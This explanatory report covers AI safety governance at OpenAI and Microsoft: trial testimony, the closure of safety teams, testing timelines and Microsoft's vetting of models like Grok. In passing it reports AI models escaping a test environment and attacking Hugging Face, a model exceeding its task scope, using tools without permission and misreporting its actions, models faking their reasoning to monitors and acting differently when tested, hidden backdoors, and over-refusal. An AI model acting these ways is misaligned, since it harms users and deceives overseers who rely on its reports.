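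The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, named it the next day when he questioned David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits. Molo asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said that a nonprofit's directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to the Piedmont Exedra.

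Molo's question conflicts with Murati's testimony that the model did go through review. Schizer was giving an opinion on facts Molo asked him to assume, and Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour. Murati's account is better evidence of what happened because she was testifying about her own actions.

Microsoft ran the India test in late 2022 with an early version of GPT-4, reportedly without the board's approval. Murati was describing a separate decision, made inside OpenAI, about a later model, which she sent to the board.

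Murati's evidence has some limits, as she now runs another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, and had a difficult relationship with Altman, who she said had undermined her. She described her criticism of him as "completely management related". She also called the difference between Kwon's and Altman's accounts "misalignment", which leaves some room for a misunderstanding. But she checked with Kwon at the time, and she testified under oath that she did not believe Altman.

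Altman defended his honesty in general terms when he testified, saying "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

If the board had already reviewed GPT-4, a lawyer might reasonably ask whether a cheaper or faster version was exempt from another review. The answer would depend on how the companies had worded their thresholds. A threshold based only on capability could miss a new version that was no more capable but had weaker safeguards. The earlier confusion over GPT-4's three enhancements raised a similar question about which changes needed approval.

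The review took place because a senior executive doubted what her chief executive had told her and knew whom to ask. A less senior member of a safety team might not have been able to question Altman's claim, or might never have heard that Kwon disagreed. A written exemption, signed by the lawyer who approved it and copied to the board, would have made his claim much easier to check and shown Microsoft's members that OpenAI was proposing to skip their review.

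McCauley, then an OpenAI director, said in video testimony that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". They dismissed Altman, the CEO, in November 2023, but OpenAI rehired him within days after staff protested and Microsoft intervened. McCauley then resigned. Microsoft, which shared the safety board with OpenAI, had therefore helped reinstate the person who reported that board's decisions to the directors. Microsoft's large investment in OpenAI is enough to explain why it intervened, even if safety reviews were not in dispute.

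### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

A nine-member jury took less than two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI and Sam Altman after the legal time limit, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jury did not decide whether Microsoft ignored the joint board in India, whether Altman misled Murati or whether OpenAI's models were safe.

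Musk's case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, and the safety testimony mattered as support for that claim. Even a win for Musk would not have been a ruling on the safety board. He wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, and the removal of Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

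OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to damage a competitor of xAI. Musk did have a commercial interest in the outcome, and his lawyers chose witnesses who would make OpenAI look bad. But the rivalry also helped outsiders learn about the safety board. Murati and Campbell testified under oath because a competitor sued OpenAI, and OpenAI's lawyers could challenge what they said.

OpenAI has long argued that developing advanced AI takes more capital than a traditional nonprofit could raise. Under cross-examination at the trial, Campbell agreed that commercial AI products need huge amounts of computing power, such as Microsoft supplied, but she said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". If she is right, OpenAI could have done useful safety work without becoming so dependent on Microsoft. But it would probably have had less influence over how companies release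 the most capable models, because it might not have been building them.

### The board under the newer agreements

The terms Microsoft and OpenAI have announced since then leave the board's powers unclear. The October 2025 agreement calls for "appropriate safety guardrails" on models built after AGI, but it is unclear whether the joint board, OpenAI or Microsoft alone would decide what is appropriate. Microsoft also kept its rights to the model weights, so a safety review at OpenAI cannot physically prevent it from adapting a model and putting it into a product itself.

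The April 2026 revision lets OpenAI sell through other clouds, but Microsoft and OpenAI designed the joint board for two companies. If OpenAI offers a model through Amazon, Amazon's reviewers may also want to test it, but they have no known place on the board. Microsoft's reviewers might have to assess a model whose release would benefit one of Microsoft's main competitors.

OpenAI's products will still normally launch first on Azure, so a joint review before launch could cover the version Amazon later sells. It would not cover changes Amazon made afterwards, such as different filters or instructions. The 2023 paper left this kind of product review to Microsoft alone, and Amazon would presumably expect to review its own products alone too.

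## Safety teams inside a lab under commercial pressure: OpenAI

A joint review with Microsoft depends on people at OpenAI who test the model and record what they find. OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff repeatedly since 2023. It has closed three teams concerned with the long-term consequences of AI, and the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that it had closed a fourth, which OpenAI denies. That summer OpenAI halted some of its training over safety, and in September it cancelled the release of a new model.

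Dave Willner, who ran OpenAI's trust and safety team, stepped down in July 2023. OpenAI eventually stopped looking for a successor and divided the work among three groups, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), which cites The Information. Safety Systems would handle the safe release of models, Superalignment would study AI more intelligent than people, and Preparedness would assess how dangerous the underlying models were. Two other groups, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, dealt mainly with policy and the company's purpose.

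| Team | Job | Size | Dates | What became of its people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Keep AI smarter than humans under human control | Probably under 30 | July 2023 to May 2024 | Both leaders resigned; OpenAI moved the others to different teams |
| AGI Readiness | Prepare the company and society for AGI | Unclear | Closed October 2024 | Its head left; others moved or left |
| Mission Alignment | Explain OpenAI's mission | Six or seven | September 2024 to February 2026 | Its head became chief futurist, then resigned; others changed teams |
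| Preparedness | Test models for catastrophic risks | Unclear | From October 2023; OpenAI says it still exists | Senior staff in existing teams now cover separate risks |

### Superalignment

OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the company's Superalignment team. Both resigned in May 2024, around the launch of GPT-4o, and OpenAI moved the team's remaining staff elsewhere in the company, according to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Sun Journal. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (The Verge, *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*).

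It is unclear whether OpenAI was giving the team the compute it had promised. The New Yorker put the team's share at 1 to 2%, which OpenAI disputes, and Fortune reported in 2024 that the promised 20% never arrived, according to the AI newsletter Obsolete. But OpenAI had promised 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, while the 1 to 2% seems to be a share of all the compute the company was running. If OpenAI's supply was growing fast, the team could have had a small share of the total in its first year and still have been on course to get what OpenAI had promised.

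That would not explain the complaint about the better chips. OpenAI closed the team after about ten months, so nobody can check whether the team would have received the rest of the compute.

Commercial pressure was probably only part of the reason for the closure. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, quickly changed his mind, and stayed away from the company after Altman returned. His absence, which had more to do with the attempt to remove Altman than with any product, had left Superalignment without one of its two leaders for about six months.

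OpenAI was also losing safety researchers one at a time. Kokotajlo, who quit in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and that about 16 were left by August. He said the departures were not coordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up". Kokotajlo is a critic of OpenAI and had been gone for four months when he gave these figures. They also depend on whom he counted as working on AGI safety.

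### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving after more than six years and that the company was disbanding the team. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that the team's economists moved under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and that OpenAI distributed the other members among different teams.

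Some of them found no suitable role elsewhere in OpenAI. Campbell, who testified in Musk's lawsuit, could have looked for another job there but left because she saw none that would let her continue the work she wanted to do. She told the jury it would be "difficult to achieve the mission" without that kind of work, according to the Piedmont Exedra.

Brundage complained that OpenAI had increasingly limited what he could publish, but he did not blame a rival or an investor for the closure. He wrote that AI companies in general cut corners because their interests differ from society's and it is hard to verify how careful they are. He also said that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and thought OpenAI's leaders would mostly agree. OpenAI offered him funding, compute credits and early access to models for his independent work, but he had not decided whether to accept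 because doing so might compromise his independence.

Meyer suggested a more ordinary explanation. As OpenAI grew, it hired senior policy people with government experience, and they took over parts of Brundage's work until little remained except planning for AGI. This often happens to early employees of fast-growing companies. The closure of AGI Readiness is therefore weak evidence that competition shrinks safety teams, though a company that cared more about the team's work might have kept it going under someone else.

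OpenAI's Mission Alignment team had six or seven people, led by Joshua Achiam, until the company closed it in February 2026. OpenAI describes the team as a communications function that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission, so it matters less than its name suggests. Some of the press took it for a technical safety team, and Gizmodo thought it was the apparent successor to Superalignment. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) cites Platformer's report that OpenAI had created the team to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

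If OpenAI's description is right, the closure didn't take any testers or alignment researchers off work on its models. Lists of OpenAI's closed safety teams tend to count it alongside Superalignment, which makes the pattern look worse than it was.

### Preparedness

OpenAI announced the Preparedness team in October 2023 to study catastrophic risks, which it defined as incidents that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. The team's tests covered cyberattacks, persuasion, models acting on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Obsolete. OpenAI moved the team's first head, Massachusetts Institute of Technology professor Aleksander Mądry, to another research role after less than a year, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Another senior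 official responsible for catastrophic risk stepped down abruptly in 2025.

OpenAI's Preparedness team never had the final say on launches. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

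In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had been head of safety systems since 2024 and had worked on the preparedness evaluations, told staff he was leaving. Saachi Jain took over as interim head, reporting to Glaese (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

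Chen, a senior executive, explained the merger in a memo that WIRED saw. He told staff that the demands on safety kept increasing because OpenAI was training models much faster, and that release cycles had "come down greatly in turn". He thereby acknowledged that safety staff had more work and less time to do it. This was a reason to bring them closer to the researchers, as Microsoft had done when it embedded ethics specialists in product teams.

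In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) sets out which parts of the story the company contested.

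The Financial Times and OpenAI agree that senior staff in existing teams now each answer for a subject such as biological risk or cybersecurity. Nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree about whether these people still make up a Preparedness team. OpenAI has denied the newspaper's report, and neither side has withdrawn its account.

This may partly be a disagreement about what counts as a team. OpenAI could reasonably call several research leaders with one boss a team. The Financial Times may have meant a group with its own head, whose members work together every day. OpenAI's statement leaves out details that would help settle the question, such as how many people work only on Preparedness and who runs it from day to day.

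The difference could matter when a danger spans more than one subject. If a model scored just under the thresholds for both hacking and improving itself, each research leader could pass it, although the two abilities together might be more worrying than either alone. A single team would be more likely to notice this. Jain could notice too, but also runs the rest of safety systems. The Safety Advisory Group might catch the problem if it gets the results early enough to consider them.

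The timing also drew criticism because the reported change came only weeks after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

Several other people with safety or ethics roles left that summer. Achiam resigned days before Heidecke's exit became public, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). But ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) noted that OpenAI was also losing commercial leaders, including its chief revenue officer and chief operating officer. The safety staff's departures therefore partly reflected wider turnover.

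### How long testers get

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to use the Preparedness tests. Leaders had set a May 2024 launch date, and testers squeezed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. One person told The Washington Post that OpenAI had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". Meyer's sources said nine days rather than a week. Both figures could be right if the week covered only the Preparedness tests and the nine days covered all the safety work.

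An anonymous member of the Preparedness team told the Post that the week was enough to complete the tests, though the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed for weeks so that it could start as soon as the model arrived, and had booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it had also agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

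The fallback was sensible because it let the testers reject the newest version without asking executives to give up the launch date, a much harder request. But it could only work if they found the problem within the week, and the Safety Advisory Group also had limited time to study the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, and it held back some multimedia features at launch. The team member said the staff's reaction had been "Let's not do it again," and OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

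Rivalry probably influenced the date. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference.

OpenAI's promise of more time does not seem to have lasted. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had given testers less than a week for safety checks on an upcoming major model, less time than for earlier releases. That year OpenAI also revised its framework to rely more on automated tests, which it said could keep up with faster releases.

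The shorter period is less alarming than it sounds because software can run tests overnight that once took human evaluators days. But people still have to read the results, and a surprising result often leads to more tests.

Releases came even faster in 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, followed it with GPT-6 Sol and Luna the same month, and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. GPT-6 Astra seems to have had more time than GPT-4o. More than three weeks passed between OpenAI's first public warning about the model's abilities and its launch, although it is unclear how much of that time OpenAI spent testing it.

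### The pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. OpenAI says it used the time to isolate its systems better, tighten network controls, expand monitoring and strengthen its alignment training. It then resumed smaller work under stricter rules but held back some larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It restarted a large run on 28 August.

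On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber abilities, so it expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This is a fairly clear case of a published threshold affecting a lab's actions before a launch. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached the threshold. It still planned a broad release soon, but limited the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first.

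In August, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some model work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". The temporary pause ran counter to the race model, which would predict that a lab losing ground to a rival takes more risks.

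But OpenAI had just suffered a public security failure, so a pause was also in its commercial interest. Governments and customers would have been less forgiving of another escape. The pause was short and covered only part of the company's work.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence that safety staff could affect a release. OpenAI announced on 28 September that it had shelved the model after internal tests, the day before its developer conference, where it had previously unveiled new products. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its task and telling users what it had done.

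NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the new model was less inclined to give up on hard tasks, a fault OpenAI calls "model laziness". But it also tried to use external tools even when that could create safety risks. The two behaviors may be related, since a model that keeps trying is more likely to try something it has no permission to do. Jain told The Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not name.

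Jain reported to Glaese, who ran research as well as safety. Jain's team probably raised the objection. If so, a safety team inside a research organisation helped to stop a launch, which Google's reviewers failed to do with Bard. It is less clear whether the team could have stopped it alone. The framework lets OpenAI's leaders reject a safety recommendation, so they must at least have accepted this one.

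Two things made this decision easier. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, so customers already had a strong new model and lost only an upgrade. Customers would also have noticed the faults. Companies that let an AI agent work in their systems care a lot whether it exceeds its permissions or misreports what it did, so releasing the model could have cost OpenAI business. The same staff would face a harder test with a model that behaved well for customers but could provide dangerous information about pathogens.

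In a blog post about limits on superintelligence, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI's September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models had hurt it competitively, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They asked for common standards so that careful developers would not be at a disadvantage. In November, an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases.

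### Doubts among the staff

These decisions have not reassured everyone at OpenAI. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at both companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard or impossible to contain in tests. They also said some models had hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

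Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Staff with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Several employees at frontier AI companies thought their leaders no longer understood how serious the risks were.

The sources are anonymous, so it is hard to know how typical they are, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. They also described what they feared executives would do, and the companies had so far not released the models in question. But the sources have seen tests that outsiders have not, and more than two dozen of them told a similar story.

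Keeping a dangerous model inside the company could weaken a safety team's position, because a release review happens only when someone wants to release a model. A model used internally for months might never reach one. Mills reported that unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI's rule on "Critical" models applies during development for the same reason, but such a rule needs testers with access to models long before launch.

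### Investors and rivals

OpenAI's safety teams face two easily confused pressures, one from investors and one from rival labs. Investors want the company to earn enough to justify its valuation, and would want that even without a close competitor. Rivals put a lab at a disadvantage if it launches late, even when its investors are patient.

The evidence for investor pressure is mostly about how OpenAI organises itself. According to Constantin, OpenAI called the change to Preparedness "streamlining" before its planned stock market listing. ETV Bharat reports that the listing could value the company at up to $1 trillion and might come in 2027, not 2026 as earlier expected. Before that, OpenAI had to convince investors that its revenue would justify a $500 billion valuation, according to the Financial Times report *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*. One person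 told the newspaper that work outside the central teams had become "increasingly political". That person was talking about research in general, but a safety team outside the product groups could easily have the same experience.

A stock market listing can also give safety staff some leverage. OpenAI and Anthropic both need to persuade governments that their models are not too dangerous while persuading Wall Street that their businesses are growing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). It would be expensive for either company if one of its models broke into another company shortly before its shares went on sale. But customers can press for fewer restrictions. Anthropic updated its models in September partly because of complaints that they refused too many legitimate requests.

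Pressure from rivals shows up more in deadlines. The launch of GPT-4o fits this pattern, as does OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025, a memo in which Altman called for improvements to ChatGPT, according to TechBriefly (2026). Researchers on projects unrelated to language models had requests for resources cut or refused. It is not clear whether safety staff did too. OpenAI closed Mission Alignment two months after the memo but did not link the closure to it.

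Chen's July memo is harder to classify. He blamed faster training and shorter release cycles, which could result from pressure from rivals or investors, or from OpenAI getting better at building models.

Rivals can also affect a safety team through investors. OpenAI's annual revenue rose from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August 2026, according to ETV Bharat, but Anthropic's rose from $9 billion to $47 billion by May. Investors would probably have been delighted with OpenAI's growth on its own, but Anthropic's gave them a reason to ask why OpenAI was falling behind.

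Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said companies kept building systems they could not reliably align because of commercial pressure and because they feared "less responsible" competitors, according to Fortune (2026). He also said that more senior employees were more worried. If that is also true at OpenAI, its safety staff may have allies among the executives who set launch dates, but those executives may feel no freer to slow down than the staff do.

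Microsoft hardly figures in the accounts of these closures. The former employees who have explained why they left blamed OpenAI's own priorities.

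## Checking models bought from several labs

When a lab gives its testers less time, the companies that sell its models have more faults to catch. Microsoft's reviewers used to face this problem mainly with OpenAI. Microsoft now also sells or uses models from Anthropic, xAI, the Chinese lab DeepSeek and many smaller suppliers, and it is training more of its own.

Reviewers cannot retrain a bought model. They usually have only the supplier's documents, a way to send prompts to the model, and the filters they can put around it.

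### From one supplier to several

Microsoft's Office assistant, Copilot, relied on OpenAI's models until 2025. That summer, customers complained that it was buggy and not good enough at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises reporting by The Information that Charles Lamanna, then a Microsoft president, proposed paying Anthropic for its models. "At the time, that was heresy," Lamanna said, because Microsoft could use OpenAI's models at no extra cost. He persuaded Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, with demonstrations in which Anthropic's models did better, and Microsoft brought them into Office that September.

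Lamanna also thought it dangerous to design Copilot around "model monogamy", since the product would come to depend on one model's behaviour. He was talking about product quality, but the point applies to safety too, because filters and instructions that reviewers have tuned to one model's faults may miss another's.

Microsoft has since built a router, software that sends each task to the cheapest model that can do it well. Most Office users let the router choose the model. As OpenAI's models caught up with Anthropic's, Lamanna had Copilot use OpenAI's more, because Microsoft runs those for free. Microsoft will still pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year.

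The router makes a reviewer's job harder because the model behind a feature can change while the feature looks the same. If each supplier updated its model four times a year, reviewers would have four updates to check for a feature that uses one supplier and twelve for a feature that uses three. Parekh says the router chooses models based on cost and quality, and does not mention safety scores.

### What reviewers can find out

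Reviewers usually start with the supplier's model card, which describes a model's tests and limits, but it may arrive late. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4* (2025). xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, by which time Microsoft had been testing the model for weeks.

xAI reported in the model card that Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests when the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message, included xAI's refusal policy. This matters to resellers because businesses that buy a model through a cloud service normally write their own system prompts, so they could buy Grok 4 without much of the protection xAI had measured.

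Suppliers may also keep secret how much compute they used to train a model, which matters for Microsoft's dangerous-capability tests. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft runs a first round of tests if it fine-tunes another company's model with more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If Microsoft does not know that figure, it assumes 10^25 operations and tests above a third of that, about 3.3 × 10^24. If the model actually took 10^26 operations, Microsoft tests after a tenth as much fine-tuning compute as the normal rule requires. If the model took fewer than 10^25, testing starts later than it would under the normal rule. Reselling a model without fine-tuning it does not meet this condition.

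Reviewers can still learn a lot about a model without its weights by sending it prompts. Microsoft's *Safety evaluations transparency note* describes an automated version of this work that the company offers its customers. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o attacks the customer's application, and another grades the answers for severity. The result is a defect rate, the share of answers above a chosen severity.

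Microsoft found that the automated grades matched human ones fairly well on sexual and self-harm content but less well on violence and hate. It warns that the tool can give a severe answer a low score and cannot replace expert testers. The tool may also use an OpenAI model to grade a competitor's model.

Prompts can also mislead testers. Researchers at Microsoft found that reasoning models behave differently when they detect a test, and are more likely to comply with harmful requests that seem hypothetical. A model may also have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular phrase, which a tester is unlikely to guess. Microsoft has built a scanner that looks for such phrases in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Scanning is possible with DeepSeek's R1, but not with a model that stays on its maker's computers.

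### DeepSeek R1 and Grok

Microsoft added R1 to its catalogue a few days after DeepSeek released it in January 2025, as Foley reported in *Microsoft makes DeepSeek R1 model available via Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* (2025). Nadella was in a rush to test and deploy R1, and later Grok 3, according to *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*, a newsletter by Tom Warren of The Verge.

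Microsoft wrote in *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry* that it had put the model through "rigorous red teaming", automated tests and extensive security reviews. It switched on a content filter by default, though customers could opt out, and designed its hosting to keep their data inside Azure. A few days is enough for automated tests and a short red-team exercise, but it leaves little time to fix a fault and test again.

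Days before Grok 4's release, the Grok chatbot posted a series of pro-Hitler views on X, according to Dataconomy's *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (2025). Microsoft usually offers new OpenAI models on the day they come out, but it red-teamed Grok 4 throughout July. One source told Warren that some of the early reports were "very ugly". In August, Microsoft was still preparing a private preview for a handful of customers.

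Microsoft worked with xAI on safety for a month before opening Grok 4 to everyone, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry*. The model's Azure card, Microsoft's *Grok 4* (2025), is dated September, which puts the delay at roughly eight to twelve weeks. Even after that work, Microsoft's evaluators found Grok 4 "less aligned" than the other models they compared it with. It was more likely to produce harmful content and scored lower on jailbreak tests.

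Microsoft's evaluators found little improvement in two newer models, as described in the company's model cards *grok-4-20-reasoning* and *grok-4.3*. The company did tighten its safeguards, as the table shows.

| Model | Microsoft's finding | Safeguards on Azure | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Tested before release | Content filter on by default, with an opt-out | A few days after DeepSeek's release |
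| Grok 4 | Less aligned than comparable models | Filter on by default; customers advised to add safety instructions | Roughly eight to twelve weeks after xAI's release |
| Grok 4.1 | Customers advised to run their own tests | A safety prompt that customers cannot disable | On sale |
| Grok 4.20 | Less safe; jailbreaks succeed significantly more often | Filter and safety instructions required | Generally available |
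| Grok 4.3 | Less safe; jailbreaks succeed significantly more often | Filter and safety instructions required | Preview |

The fixed safety prompt in Grok 4.1 looks like a response to the weakness in xAI's card, because customers could no longer leave out the safety instructions. Microsoft has not linked the two. It warned Grok 4.3 customers that the required safeguards "will probably not mitigate all the risks".

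Publicity may explain the Grok 4 delay just as well as the test results do. Microsoft was about to sell a model whose chatbot had praised Hitler, and R1 had no comparable scandal. But the later safeguards came after press coverage had died down, so they are better evidence than the delay that reviewers' findings made a difference.

### Who answers for a failure

According to its customer guide, Microsoft divides the more than 1,900 models in its Foundry catalogue into two groups. It hosts and sells the first group, which includes Grok, under its own terms and reviews those models against its Responsible AI Standard. Partners and outside developers supply the second group, which makes up the vast majority of the catalogue. They usually check the models themselves and set their own terms.

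Claude is in the second group, and Microsoft tells customers that it has not evaluated Anthropic's models in Foundry. In the preview version of the service, Claude runs on Anthropic's own infrastructure and Microsoft handles billing and access, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Whether Microsoft has evaluated a model therefore doesn't show which model is safer. Microsoft evaluated Grok and found that it fell short, but it leaves the testing of Claude to Anthropic.

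In both groups, customers must choose a suitable model, follow the law and add appropriate safeguards. If a hospital builds an assistant on Claude through Foundry and the assistant gives dangerous advice, Anthropic's terms cover the model and the hospital is responsible for how it used the model. If Claude gives the same advice inside Copilot, which Microsoft built, Microsoft's own review should have caught the problem.

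Microsoft can make such products safer without changing the model. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, needs the user's permission before it sends or changes anything. This limits the damage the model can do, whichever lab trained it. Microsoft's red team and its Sensitive Uses reviewers helped identify the risks, and the company tested the agent with early customers for about three months before general release.

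The rewritten Responsible AI Standard also includes, for the first time, a chapter on finished AI applications that Microsoft buys from others. Staff must assess the supplier's documents, test how people will use the application, and record any remaining risk and their reason for going ahead, so that someone can check that reason after a failure.

Amazon and Google also resell other labs' models, through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Bedrock did not offer Grok 4 when Microsoft opened it to all customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials*. Amazon's reviewers may have turned it down, or Amazon may have had no deal with xAI. A reviewer at Amazon or Google who found a serious fault in Claude would be criticising a product from Anthropic, which their employer both invests in and competes with.

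### Training its own models

Under its contract with OpenAI, Microsoft could not build powerful general-purpose models until 2025, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Joins AI Firms Calling for Caution With Cutting-Edge Models* (2026). Suleyman, who leads its superintelligence effort, presented seven new models in June 2026 and described the goal as "humanist superintelligence", according to TechRadar's *‘We need an AI that places humanity first’* (2026). He wants Microsoft to release state-of-the-art models by 2027.

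Depending less on a partner means taking over safety work that the partner used to do. The developers of Microsoft's image models, for example, filtered violent and sexually exploitative material out of the training data, then tested the first model without safeguards. They added filters and made the ones concerning children stricter, accepting that this would block some harmless pictures.

Someone also has to decide what a general reasoning model should do when an instruction conflicts with a rule, train it to do that, and check that it still does when nothing suggests it is being tested. OpenAI's researchers did this work for the models Microsoft licensed. Microsoft now needs its own alignment researchers to work alongside the people who train its models.

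Its framework also requires tests for signs of dangerous capabilities during training, several more before release, and others at least every six months. The 2026 version covers loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. These tests need staff who can tell whether a model is hiding something.

It is unclear how many such people Microsoft has. In his March 2026 memo, Nadella promised "talent and compute" for the superintelligence effort, but the passages The Indian Express quoted were about useful products, lower costs and research breakthroughs. MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's first reasoning model, went to selected customers before its public preview in August. Its developers focused on harmful content, misuse for hacking and the risks of letting it act as an agent.

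### The draft code of conduct

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026. The company's model developers wrote the 15,000-word document after consulting experts in law, ethics and philosophy. Under the draft, models should not deceive users, escape human control or have legal rights. A model that cannot finish a task without breaking the rules should leave it unfinished. That rule is a response to incidents like the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face.

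Claims Journal reported that the draft seemed stricter than OpenAI's and Anthropic's equivalents in a few areas, including its ban on making AI seem human. Microsoft also said it would accept less capable or less autonomous models for the sake of safety, which would make it harder to catch up with its suppliers. Suleyman said there was "no flat stop here" and that "we have to keep developing."

Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training. It asked for outside comments and plans to apply a finished version from 2027, so it released MAI-Thinking-1 before settling the rules for that model's successors. The draft is evidence of what Microsoft's developers intend. It will be clearer whether they keep to it when a model that follows the rules does worse than a competitor on a task customers care about.

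### Can reviewers refuse a supplier?

Having many suppliers could strengthen Microsoft's reviewers. When Microsoft depended on OpenAI alone, rejecting a model would have left it with little to sell. With several suppliers, reviewers can show that one model is worse than the rest, and the company can hold it back without losing many customers. Microsoft held back Grok 4 for two or three months.

But Microsoft sold the model anyway, and it kept selling later versions that its own evaluators had found less safe. Refusing one entry in a catalogue of 1,900 should be fairly easy, so this is a poor sign for harder cases, such as rejecting a model that runs Copilot. The router does make it easier to send Copilot's work to other models, but the model switches reported so far were about quality and cost.

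There is stronger evidence that the work is spreading reviewers thin. Microsoft has offered at least nine xAI models since May 2025, and each new version needs testing. It leaves the testing of most models in its catalogue to their suppliers. It has also brought in ten outside firms for general risk assessment and red teaming, plus eight firms and government institutes with expertise in areas such as biological weapons. These outside experts add skills Microsoft may lack, but its use of them also suggests that its own staff could not do everything.

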